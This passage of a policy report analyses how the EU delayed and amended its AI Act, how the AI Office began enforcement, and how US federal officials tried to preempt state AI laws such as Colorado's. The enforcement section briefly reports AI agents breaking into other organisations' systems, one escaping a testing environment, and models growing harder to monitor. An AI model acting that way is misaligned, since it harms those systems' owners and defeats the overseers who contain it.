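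The Commission's proposal would have given companies six months to prepare for the Annex III rules once standards or other support were ready. To estimate how much delay was needed, the table adds six months to three possible readiness dates and compares each estimate with the actual delay of sixteen months.

| Support ready | Rules could start | Delay needed | Remainder of the 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|
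| 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 6 months | 10 months |
| 2 January 2027 | 2 July 2027 | 11 months | 5 months |
| 2 June 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months | None |

Much of the support was unfinished in late July 2026, so even a government with no economic rivals could have justified a delay of about six months. The full sixteen months were necessary only if companies would have to wait until June 2027 for the rest, more than two years after the standards bodies' original deadline. Any delay beyond what was necessary does not prove competitive pressure, because Parliament and the Council may have wanted a margin in case the standards slipped again, or more time for national governments to set up their authorities.

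The EU could have started the rules on time despite the late standards. The Commission's proposal would have accepted guidelines or "common specifications", technical rules that the Commission can write itself, in place of standards. The EU could also have started the duties on time and delayed the fines, as it did for a year with general-purpose models. But late standards made an on-time start more expensive. In the two-government game, they raise c, the cost of keeping the law, which can lead a government to loosen it even if m, the business it fears losing, stays the same.

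Several other changes had nothing to do with standards. Companies had been under the AI literacy duty since February 2025 and needed no technical standard to train their staff. The register and the concessions to mid-sized companies didn't depend on one either. The European Commission instead justified these changes as reducing the burden on business, and its proposal opens with a commitment to strengthen Europe's competitiveness. Late standards therefore account for much of the postponement, while the permanent changes fit the rivalry explanation better, although a wish to reduce paperwork could also explain them.

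### Why fixed dates replaced the Commission's trigger

Under the Commission's proposal, companies could not have known the start date far in advance. The rules would have applied six months after the Commission decided that enough support was available for the uses in Annex III, or twelve months after for products. The European Parliament and Council of the EU set fixed dates instead, citing legal certainty and the need to avoid further delays.

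Supporters of the Act got fixed dates that the Commission cannot change by its own decision. In return, companies got the longest delay that the Commission's proposal allowed, even if the standards arrive early.

Fixed dates also change companies' incentives. Companies help write the standards, and under the trigger, slow work on them would have postponed the rules, up to the final deadline. Now slow work only leaves companies less time to use the standards before the rules apply. A known date gives them more reason to start spending on compliance.

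The protection is limited because Parliament and the Council can amend the dates again. If the standards are still missing in 2027, opponents can repeat the argument that succeeded in 2026.

### The missing impact assessment

The European Commission usually publishes an impact assessment with a major proposal, comparing the options and estimating their effects. It did not publish one for the Digital Omnibus on AI. It called the amendments technical and said there were no policy options that could "meaningfully be tested and compared". Instead, it published a staff working document setting out its reasoning, the expected savings and the views it had gathered. Its consultations included a four-week call for evidence on the whole digital package, which drew 513 responses and closed on 14 October 2025, 36 days before the proposal appeared.

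The negotiations undermine the claim that there were no options. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates over a trigger and a weaker literacy duty over none, and an assessment could have compared these alternatives. It could also have estimated how many people would be wrongly turned down by biased hiring or credit software during a sixteen-month delay. The Commission said its proposal would not alter the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because it left the scope and the substantive requirements unchanged. This overlooks the delay itself, which leaves a job applicant in 2026 with less protection against unfair treatment because the rules do not start until the end of 2027.

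The Commission had already faced similar criticism over earlier proposals. In November 2025 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared several that it treated as urgent, including an omnibus on corporate sustainability rules. The inquiry did not cover the AI proposal.

An opposite complaint is that the changes left businesses with almost the same burden. This is largely right for the high-risk rules on hiring, credit and similar uses. White & Case advises companies that the new dates give them more time without materially reducing the work, and that the simplified route for smaller firms keeps many of the substantive requirements. The complaint is less convincing for products, where the new definition of a safety component may permanently remove some systems from the high-risk category.

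### General-purpose models

The amendment kept the main duties on general-purpose models, including the extra ones for models with systemic risk. But it removed the Commission's power to make the code of practice for these models generally valid across the EU. Developers can still use this voluntary code to show compliance if the Commission judges it adequate.

The EU relaxed the hiring rules and kept the frontier-model rules, which is the opposite of what we would expect if doubts about AGI had driven the amendment. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because most of the AGI forecasts were for dates that had not yet arrived.

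The result also seems to fit competition for business better than the version of the rivalry explanation in which governments race to the most powerful AI. The EU gave relief to ordinary businesses that build or use high-risk systems, which far outnumber the developers of frontier models. A government afraid of losing the race would have had good reason to cut its frontier-model rules. Most of the companies that train the largest models are American or Chinese, so lighter rules for them would have done less for European industry.

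Parliament and the Council also strengthened the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The office now has sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, such as a chatbot sold by the company that trained its model, and AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise AI in some sensitive areas, including policing, border control and the courts.

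The Commission had proposed to define the Office's powers over these systems later, in secondary legislation, but Parliament and the Council wrote them into the law itself. The Office can inspect companies, demand access to their systems and make their promises legally binding. If a company refuses to cooperate, the Office can charge it penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day the refusal continues. The Commission estimated that using these powers would require 53 full-time posts, 15 of which it could fill by moving existing employees.

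### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Developers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their extra duties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers, found the Office very cooperative before August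 and reads the requests as a sign that the Office now expects companies to have their documents ready. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

The Commission became more forceful after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems. On 11 September a spokesman told developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that a recall is the Act's toughest measure and that the Commission had not previously raised it in public over specific incidents.

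dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that by 9 October the Commission had demanded information from both companies about the attacks. The companies had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office considered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The OpenAI agent escaped from a testing environment, while much of the Act concerns models that companies have already put on the EU market. The case may therefore help settle how far the frontier-model rules apply to development and testing.

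According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission sent further questions in November. It asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin that month.

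These steps suggest that fear of losing investment had not made the EU unwilling to confront American developers. But asking questions carries little risk for the EU. A large fine or a recall would be a much harder test of its willingness, since either could lead a company to delay or withhold its models in Europe. Some campaigners doubt that the Office can check the answers it receives. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other groups point out that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results independently.

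### A withdrawn proposal and possible further changes

The EU had already abandoned one planned AI law. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation, for example by letting courts presume in some cases that a company's fault had caused the harm. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. It did so during the Paris summit at which Vance criticised excessive regulation, but negotiations had been slow for more than two years, so the timing is weak evidence of American influence. The withdrawal removed no existing protection, because the directive had never become law.

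The AI Act could change again without another omnibus. When the Commission limits high-risk duties for particular products, its decisions will take effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, a period that either can extend to six. This process is much easier than passing a new law. The Commission has also announced a "Digital Fitness Check" of the EU's digital laws as a whole, which could lead to further proposals.

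According to Uuk, the Commission published a draft template in November 2026 for the fundamental rights assessments that some users of high-risk systems must carry out from the new start date of 2 December 2027. It is taking comments until 15 January 2027.

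## Case study: US federal attempts to override state AI laws

The European Union weakened its own law, whereas in the United States, the states wrote most of the AI laws and much of the pressure to weaken them came from the federal government. Between May 2025 and December 2026, supporters of preemption tried a budget bill, a defense bill, an executive order, an agency statement and a bill that would pair preemption with federal safety rules. By the end of November 2026, Congress had not enacted preemption, and no court had overturned a state AI law because of these efforts. But federal pressure may have helped stop at least one state bill from passing.

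### The ten-year moratorium

On 22 May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The vote was 215 to 214, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the moratorium covered state laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. It would have blocked rules for high-risk AI systems, such as Colorado's, and rules for frontier models, such as those California passed that September, without setting federal safety rules in their place. Late changes to the bill exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties.

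The Senate planned to pass the budget bill through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority but excludes provisions that are not mainly about the budget. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore made the moratorium a funding condition. States would have had to pause their AI laws to remain eligible for additional money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which pays for internet connections. The Senate's parliamentarian accepted this version, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog.

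The condition solved the procedural problem but gave Republican senators another reason to object. Axios (2025) reported that some already thought their own states had valuable AI laws and now also had to worry about popular internet grants. The opponents included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states, according to Inside Privacy.

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, wanted to protect laws on children's online safety and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI imitations of musicians' voices. She and Cruz agreed on a five-year version of the provision that would exempt such laws. Critics said states would still be unable to enforce any rule that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). Blackburn then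 abandoned the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing to remove the provision. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

Opposition to the moratorium was weaker than the margin suggests. Cruz himself voted for deletion once the deal had collapsed, and Thom Tillis, the only senator to vote against deletion, opposed the entire budget bill. Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and opposed the moratorium, said that a few hours earlier the measure had looked as if it might survive.

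Supporters had argued that a patchwork of state laws made it harder for American firms to compete with China. The House accepted that argument, but opposition from governors, parents and the country music industry defeated the moratorium in the Senate. Children and musicians were easy to identify as beneficiaries of state laws, and they had organised defenders. Frontier-model rules have no comparable group behind them, because they give everyone a small amount of protection against a rare disaster. Patashnik warned about this weakness in his work on reforms, and a moratorium with a few more exemptions might have passed because of it.

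### The 2025 defense bill

Congress passes a defense bill every year, so its members often try to attach proposals that might fail alone. In November 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, led an effort to add a provision overriding state AI laws to that year's bill. They hoped to prevent new rules in New York and California, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). Fisher Phillips reported that President Trump publicly asked Congress for a federal standard, either in the defense bill or in a separate bill.

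The effort soon failed. On 2 December, Scalise said the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption and that Republicans were looking elsewhere, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Democrats and several Republican legislators and governors also fiercely opposed preemption itself, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025). The defense bill was a harder route than the budget bill because defense bills normally need votes from both parties in the Senate.

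### Executive Order 14365

Nine days after Scalise's remarks, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. An order can't override state law by itself, so this one gave federal officials a set of tasks, which Ropes & Gray describe:

- The Attorney General must set up an AI Litigation Task Force that does nothing except contest state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department must publish an evaluation of "onerous" state laws, particularly those that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" or compel companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.
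- The Commerce Department must also announce when states with restrictive AI laws become ineligible for certain BEAD funds, and other agencies must consider similar conditions on their own grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, must consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, must explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful" AI output.
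- Two White House advisers must draft a bill that would preempt state AI laws.

The order's exemptions cover child safety, data centre infrastructure and state governments' own purchases of AI. They apply to the bill the advisers were to draft, so they don't prevent the task force from suing over a child-safety law.

The Commerce Department's list has no legal force, but it serves to select targets. A state on it has to expect a lawsuit or the loss of BEAD's "non-deployment" funds, which are for purposes other than building networks. States could argue that Congress should decide the conditions on federal grants, and that the Senate had just refused to attach a very similar condition to the same program.

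The task force's lawsuits face obstacles too. One theory is that state AI laws interfere with commerce between states, which the Constitution leaves largely to Congress. But Ropes & Gray note that the Supreme Court recently held that a state law is not invalid merely because it has effects in other states. Courts are more suspicious of laws that favour local companies over outsiders, but most state AI laws do not favour local companies. A state could also argue that companies are free to sell a different version of their product in that state.

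Another theory is that state laws conflict with federal law. The administration has to identify the federal law in question, but it acknowledged in the order that no national AI framework existed. Congress also refused twice in 2025 to pass preemption, which makes it even harder to argue that Congress meant to keep states out. Congress did give the FCC some power to override state rules that obstruct telecommunications services, but it is unclear how that power would extend to AI models.

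By the end of November 2026, the task force had not obtained a court ruling against a state AI law. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over Colorado's AI Act, but Colorado replaced the law before a judge decided either case. Broadband Breakfast's review of the year lists the order, a White House framework and a proposed FTC statement as the main federal attempts. It does not report that the Commerce list, the broadband condition or the FCC displaced any state law.

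Federal officials can still influence a state legislature without winning in court. In Utah, a frontier-model bill by Republican Doug Fiefia died in the state Senate in 2026 after the administration sent a letter opposing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The sequence suggests the letter mattered, though the bill may have had other problems. Such a letter is probably most effective in states the president's party controls. The letter seems not to have hurt Fiefia, who later unseated a sitting state senator.

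### The March framework and the FTC's statement

The White House sent Congress its legislative framework on 20 March 2026. The four-page document covered children's safety, data centres, intellectual property, censorship, innovation and jobs. It asked Congress to replace state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap*. The framework only made recommendations, so it changed no law, and it left Congress to decide when a burden is undue. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

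On 1 July, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on the policy statement that the executive order had requested. Under the proposal, federal law would override the conflicting parts of a law like Colorado's AI Act, which the state had replaced seven weeks before the vote.

The reasoning seems to be roughly this. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and a state requires the company to adjust the ranking because it disadvantages one ethnic group. If the original ranking was "truthful", the adjusted one misleads the employer. Federal law bans deceptive business practices, so the company cannot obey both laws, and federal law overrides the state law.

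EPIC told the FTC on 31 July that the agency "does not have the authority to preempt state law". An agency can do so only with power from Congress, and a policy statement only explains how the agency reads an existing statute. A court might agree with the FTC's reading, but it would be the statute that overrode state law, and the FTC's statement would count only as an argument.

This reading is doubtful. States have long enforced their own consumer protection laws alongside the federal one, often in cooperation with the FTC. Ropes & Gray also expects states to invoke the "major questions" doctrine, under which courts require clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great political or economic importance. A ranking of job applicants is a prediction about who will do well, so it is hard to call one version true and another false. It is also unclear who would be deceived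 if the company told employers about the adjustment.

### The June draft

*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how the administration's attitude to regulation began to change in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. After months of dismissing such risks, the White House called for a voluntary program, led by the National Security Agency, to test models' hacking abilities before release. On 12 June the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public.

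A government that wanted only to speed up its own companies would not have done this. Fear of foreign rivals can be a reason for stricter control as well as deregulation, since a dangerous model is also useful to an adversary. The change is also the opposite of what the forecast explanation describes, because officials became more willing to regulate after a warning about AI appeared to come true.

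After months of negotiation, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, in early June (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Obernolte, who had supported the 2025 moratorium, now accepted real federal duties. Trahan accepted preemption and cited Mythos as a reason for supporting the bill.

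Under the draft, developers of the most capable models would have to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and submit to independent audits. Most of these duties resembled those in state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would get $100 million a year and the power to license the auditors. In return, the draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model."

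How many state laws this would block depends on how courts read "specifically regulating". If the phrase covered only frontier-model rules, states would exchange those rules for a stronger federal version. Bullock considers this a reasonable trade but doubts that courts would read the clause so narrowly. The draft defined "development" to include training, fine-tuning and deciding whether a model is safe to release, and courts tend to look at what a law does in practice.

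Bullock cites *National Meat Association v. Harris* as a precedent. California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk, but federal law barred states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouse operations. The Supreme Court struck down the sales ban because it effectively regulated how slaughterhouses operate. Similarly, if a state passed a child-safety law for companies that operate chatbots, and a company could comply only by retraining its model, a court might treat the law as regulating development. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly have blocked Colorado's new law and the part of Texas's AI law that bans developing systems to produce child sexual abuse material.

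Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but judged that it would do more harm than good as written. The greater harm would come from blocking laws that states had not yet passed. If models became more dangerous in 2027 or 2028, states would be unable to respond, and Congress passes AI laws much less readily than states do. Industry, labour and civil society groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

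### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July, with two more sponsors from each party. The House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Section 9(b) of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would prohibit any state requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside auditing or incident reporting.

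The bill would still let states enforce general laws that don't target AI developers, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own agencies. A state could therefore keep requiring employers to check hiring software for bias. The bill mostly targets rules for frontier models, whereas the EU's Omnibus mostly relaxed rules for high-risk AI systems.

The word "new" could be read in two ways. If it refers to duties that states create after the Act passes, California could continue to enforce SB 53. If it refers to any duty that goes beyond other law, SB 53 would probably be preempted. States may not "adopt or enforce" such requirements, and "enforce" suggests that existing laws are at risk too, but then it's unclear what "new" adds.

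The bill also leaves a gap in coverage. Its ban on state rules protects anyone who builds an AI model, but its duty to publish a safety framework applies only to frontier developers that, over the previous three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI. A company that trained a very capable model after spending $800 million would have no federal duty to publish a framework, and states could not impose a new one. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so this gap could widen. However, the federal revenue threshold is far below California's $500 million a year, and the bill would reach some well-funded laboratories that sell very little.

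The timing also favours developers. The three-year limit from the June draft is gone. The ban on state rules would take effect at once, while developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and arrange their first compliance audits. The advocacy group ARI, in its statement *Reps. Trahan and Obernolte Introduce Revised AI Regulatory Measure*, welcomes some of the changes but objects to the preemption clause and the lack of any channel for whistleblowers. A simple fix for the timing problem would be to let each state rule lapse only when its federal counterpart takes effect.

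In other respects, the bill goes well beyond SB 53. The Secretary of Commerce could order a company to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. Other federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model on these grounds only through this process, which would discourage improvised measures like the one against Fable 5.

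Calling this bill a rollback would therefore be misleading if the federal government used its new powers. States would lose authority, but people in California might be better protected than before. If the Commerce Department neglected the job, Californians would lose the state rules and get little federal protection in their place.

### Trahan's proposal for a federal floor

On 19 November, after Democrats won the House, Trahan published a summary that called for floor preemption, which would leave stricter state laws in force. The table compares how the three versions would affect particular state rules.

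| State rule | June draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Floor preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Blocked for three years | At risk, depending on the meaning of "new" | Survives where it is more protective |
| A stricter audit law passed in 2028 | Blocked until the three years end | Blocked with no end date | Survives |
| A duty on employers to check hiring software for bias | Mostly unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |

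Someone would have to decide which law is more protective. Suppose the federal law required companies to report every serious incident within three days, and a state law required reports within one day but only for deaths. A court that compared the laws as a whole might strike down the state law because it covers fewer incidents, while a court that compared them duty by duty could keep the one-day deadline for deaths and apply the federal rule to everything else. The drafters could avoid years of litigation by specifying the duty-by-duty comparison.

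H.R. 9925 will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again. It would also have to pass the Senate. In September, Senators Cruz, John Thune (the majority leader) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) were negotiating a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would override state AI laws, let the government block unsafe models and require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The senators had not published a text, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

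### The case for one national standard

Supporters of preemption argue that companies cannot reasonably follow dozens of different laws. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Cruz in 2025 that it was "very difficult to imagine" complying with 50 sets of rules. The number of laws is growing, and 38 states adopted AI-related measures in 2025 alone, according to Ropes & Gray. Unlike large companies, a start-up may not be able to afford lawyers in every state.

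However, the number of state laws is a poor measure of how much they conflict. In September, Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the feared chaos had not materialised. Most states had regulated particular uses of AI in areas they already governed, and the few considering rules for developers focused largely on transparency. New York and Illinois have since joined California in passing frontier-model laws, but Bullock describes the transparency provisions of all three as substantially identical. A developer can largely prepare for them together, although Illinois also requires audits.

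The better argument for uniformity concerns frontier models. Developers usually train only one version of a model, so the strictest large state can decide how they build it for everyone, including people in other states who have no vote on that decision. Hiring rules are different because an employer in Ohio can follow Ohio's law without affecting applicants in Colorado.

Supporters can also argue that the federal government would regulate AI safety better than the states. Under Illinois's law, AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, and the state has no explicit power to write detailed rules for them. Bullock expects auditors to compete for clients by being lenient. A federal agency could license auditors and revoke the licences of those that are too lenient. It could also demand better disclosure than California gets from xAI, which complies with the state's law by publishing a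 cursory framework. California has no realistic way to make it publish a fuller one. These are good reasons for a federal law, provided that the Commerce Department is willing to enforce it. Bullock notes that its secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

Uniform rules and light rules are separate goals, though many supporters of preemption want both. A strict national standard would still give companies uniform rules. The 2025 moratorium offered no national standard, so the patchwork argument supported it only weakly. Floor preemption sets a national standard but protects stricter state laws, so some of the patchwork remains. In July, Trahan praised the FRONTIER Act for giving developers "a single, clear national standard" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).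 The November proposal gives up part of that benefit to let states go further.

### The September accord and the 2026 defense bill

While Congress negotiated, the White House sought promises directly from companies. On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The same day, the White House (2026) published an executive order titled "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". The order directed federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" but did not change the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November 2026.

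Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The accord does not displace any state law, and its voluntary promises are weaker than legal duties. A company that missed the December deadline would not automatically face a fine, and developers that never signed have made no commitment. The FTC might be able to treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice, but it would have to choose to bring a case against a company that the White House was working with.

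The accord could still make legislation easier to pass. Once companies have paid for auditors and safety teams, complying with a law that requires both costs them less. Signatories would also have a reason to want the same duties imposed on competitors that did not sign, as carmakers did under the California effect. If the January standards prove workable, Congress could copy them into a statute.

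The accord could equally give opponents an argument that legislation is unnecessary. The January standards should help show which is more likely. Standards that specify what auditors may inspect and what they must publish would be easy to turn into law. If each company can choose its own auditor and keep the results private, the accord will be of little use to Congress and may delay a bill that would have required more.

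Congress is again using the annual defense bill to make AI policy. On 3 December 2026, it was still weighing whether the bill should include stricter controls on exports of AI chips, according to the Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*. These controls would serve the goal of staying ahead of China without weakening any state's safety law. Supporters of preemption can still try to add it to the bill until the two chambers agree on a final text.

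## Comparing laws that were cut back with laws that held

Federal officials had not displaced any state AI law by the end of November 2026, but outcomes still differed widely between states. Colorado replaced its law against AI discrimination before the original took effect. California, New York and Illinois enacted laws on frontier models, while a similar bill in Utah never reached a final vote. All five states faced the same White House and many of the same companies, so comparing them may show which kinds of law are easiest to weaken.

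### Colorado's 2024 act and its replacement

Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205 on 17 May 2024. It applied when AI was a substantial factor in decisions about matters such as a person's job, loan or housing. Developers of such systems and companies using them had to take "reasonable care" to prevent discrimination, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The law presumed that a company had taken reasonable care if it followed a list of steps. For example, an employer with hiring software would run a risk-management programme, assess the software's impact and check it every year for discrimination.

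Polis had doubts about the law when he signed it, writing to legislators that a patchwork of state rules could "tamper innovation" (The Colorado Sun, 2024). Twenty-seven days later, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the law's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, promised in an open letter to revise the law (State of Colorado, 2024). They wrote that local businesses feared high costs and trouble raising capital, and said they wanted the world to know that Colorado was "open for business".

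The revision took two years. In August 2025, a tentative deal between businesses, unions and consumer groups collapsed, mainly over how liable companies should be when their AI discriminates, according to The Colorado Sun (2025). The legislature instead moved the start date from February to 30 June 2026. Polis then set up a working group, which released a draft replacement in March 2026.

Elon Musk's company xAI challenged Colorado's AI Act in court on 9 April. It argued that the law was too vague, burdened interstate commerce and violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The Justice Department (2026) joined the case on 24 April. It objected that the law required companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes by race or sex but exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity.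 One of its officials also said that America's success in "the AI race" depended on removing barriers, but the department's constitutional claim did not rely on this.

Three days later, the court approved an agreement under which Weiser would temporarily not enforce the law. Legislators introduced Senate Bill 26-189 on 1 May and passed it 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate. Polis signed it on 14 May, before any court had ruled on whether the 2024 act was constitutional.

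The table compares the two laws, based on the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) and an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

| Subject | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Required | Dropped |
| Risk-management programme, impact assessment and yearly review | Required of companies using the AI | Dropped |
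| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovery | Dropped |
| Telling people that AI is involved | Required | Required |
| Correction of wrong personal data | Required | Required |
| Human review of an adverse decision | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |

Suppose hiring software rates older applicants too low. The 2024 act would have required the employer to check for this bias. Under the replacement, the employer must tell a rejected applicant within 30 days what part the software played, and the applicant can ask for a person to reconsider the decision. The applicant can still sue under existing discrimination law, but may find it harder to prove bias because the employer no longer has to assess the software's impact.

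The replacement has some protections of its own. It sets out how courts should divide the blame between the developer and the employer, and it voids contracts that shift liability for discrimination from one to the other. A coalition of unions and consumer groups welcomed it as "a good first step", according to The Colorado Sun (2026). But Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, described the new one as "whittled down to no testing, no requirements".

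### Why Colorado retreated

The lawsuits did not determine which duties the bill removed, though they may have sped up the vote. The bill was almost identical to the working group's March draft, which predated both suits, according to Colorado Newsline's *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026). The main difference favoured consumers. Legislators cut the period companies get to fix a violation from 90 days to 60 and set it to expire in 2030.

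Federal pressure began before the suits, since Executive Order 14365 had singled out Colorado's law in December 2025. Rodriguez blamed both the technology companies' spending and the Trump administration's opposition to regulation. But the three officials had already proposed much of the retreat in their June 2024 letter, five months before Trump won the election, when they wanted to replace advance disclosure with investigations after the fact. Democrats both passed the 2024 act and replaced it, whereas Ragusa and Birkhead found that many federal repeals happened after a new party came to power and repealed its opponents' law.

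The best explanation is therefore competition for business, combined with lobbying by companies that disliked the cost. The timing also fits competition, since legislators postponed the law about five months before it was first due to take effect and replaced it seven weeks before the new date.

xAI has had less success against states that defended their laws. In March 2026 it failed to block a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported. In September it failed to block a ban on nudification apps, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). These laws raise different constitutional questions from Colorado's, so Colorado might have lost. But a lawsuit from xAI does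 not by itself force a state to retreat.

The replacement law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and businesses are already asking for more time. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked Weiser to wait at least twelve months after publishing the final rules. Weiser's office has kept the January date but said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations".

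Enforcement may start late anyway. Chung's *Minute Order* (2026), issued on 27 April, bars Weiser from acting on violations of the old law or its replacement that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request to block the law. xAI has 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules to make that request. (Davis Wright Tremaine calculated an earlier deadline, 11 June 2026, but the order refers to "final adoption of rulemaking".) If Colorado adopts the rules on 1 January, xAI will have until 29 January. The order could then prevent the state from penalizing employers for violations during the law's first weeks or months.

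### California's veto and SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first attempt at a frontier-model law, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to assess their safety, submit to independent audits and be able to shut a model down. The attorney general could have sued over violations that caused deaths, injuries or a threat to public safety, according to Ifrah Law's *New Laws for AI Developers*. Newsom objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and said smaller models might be just as dangerous.

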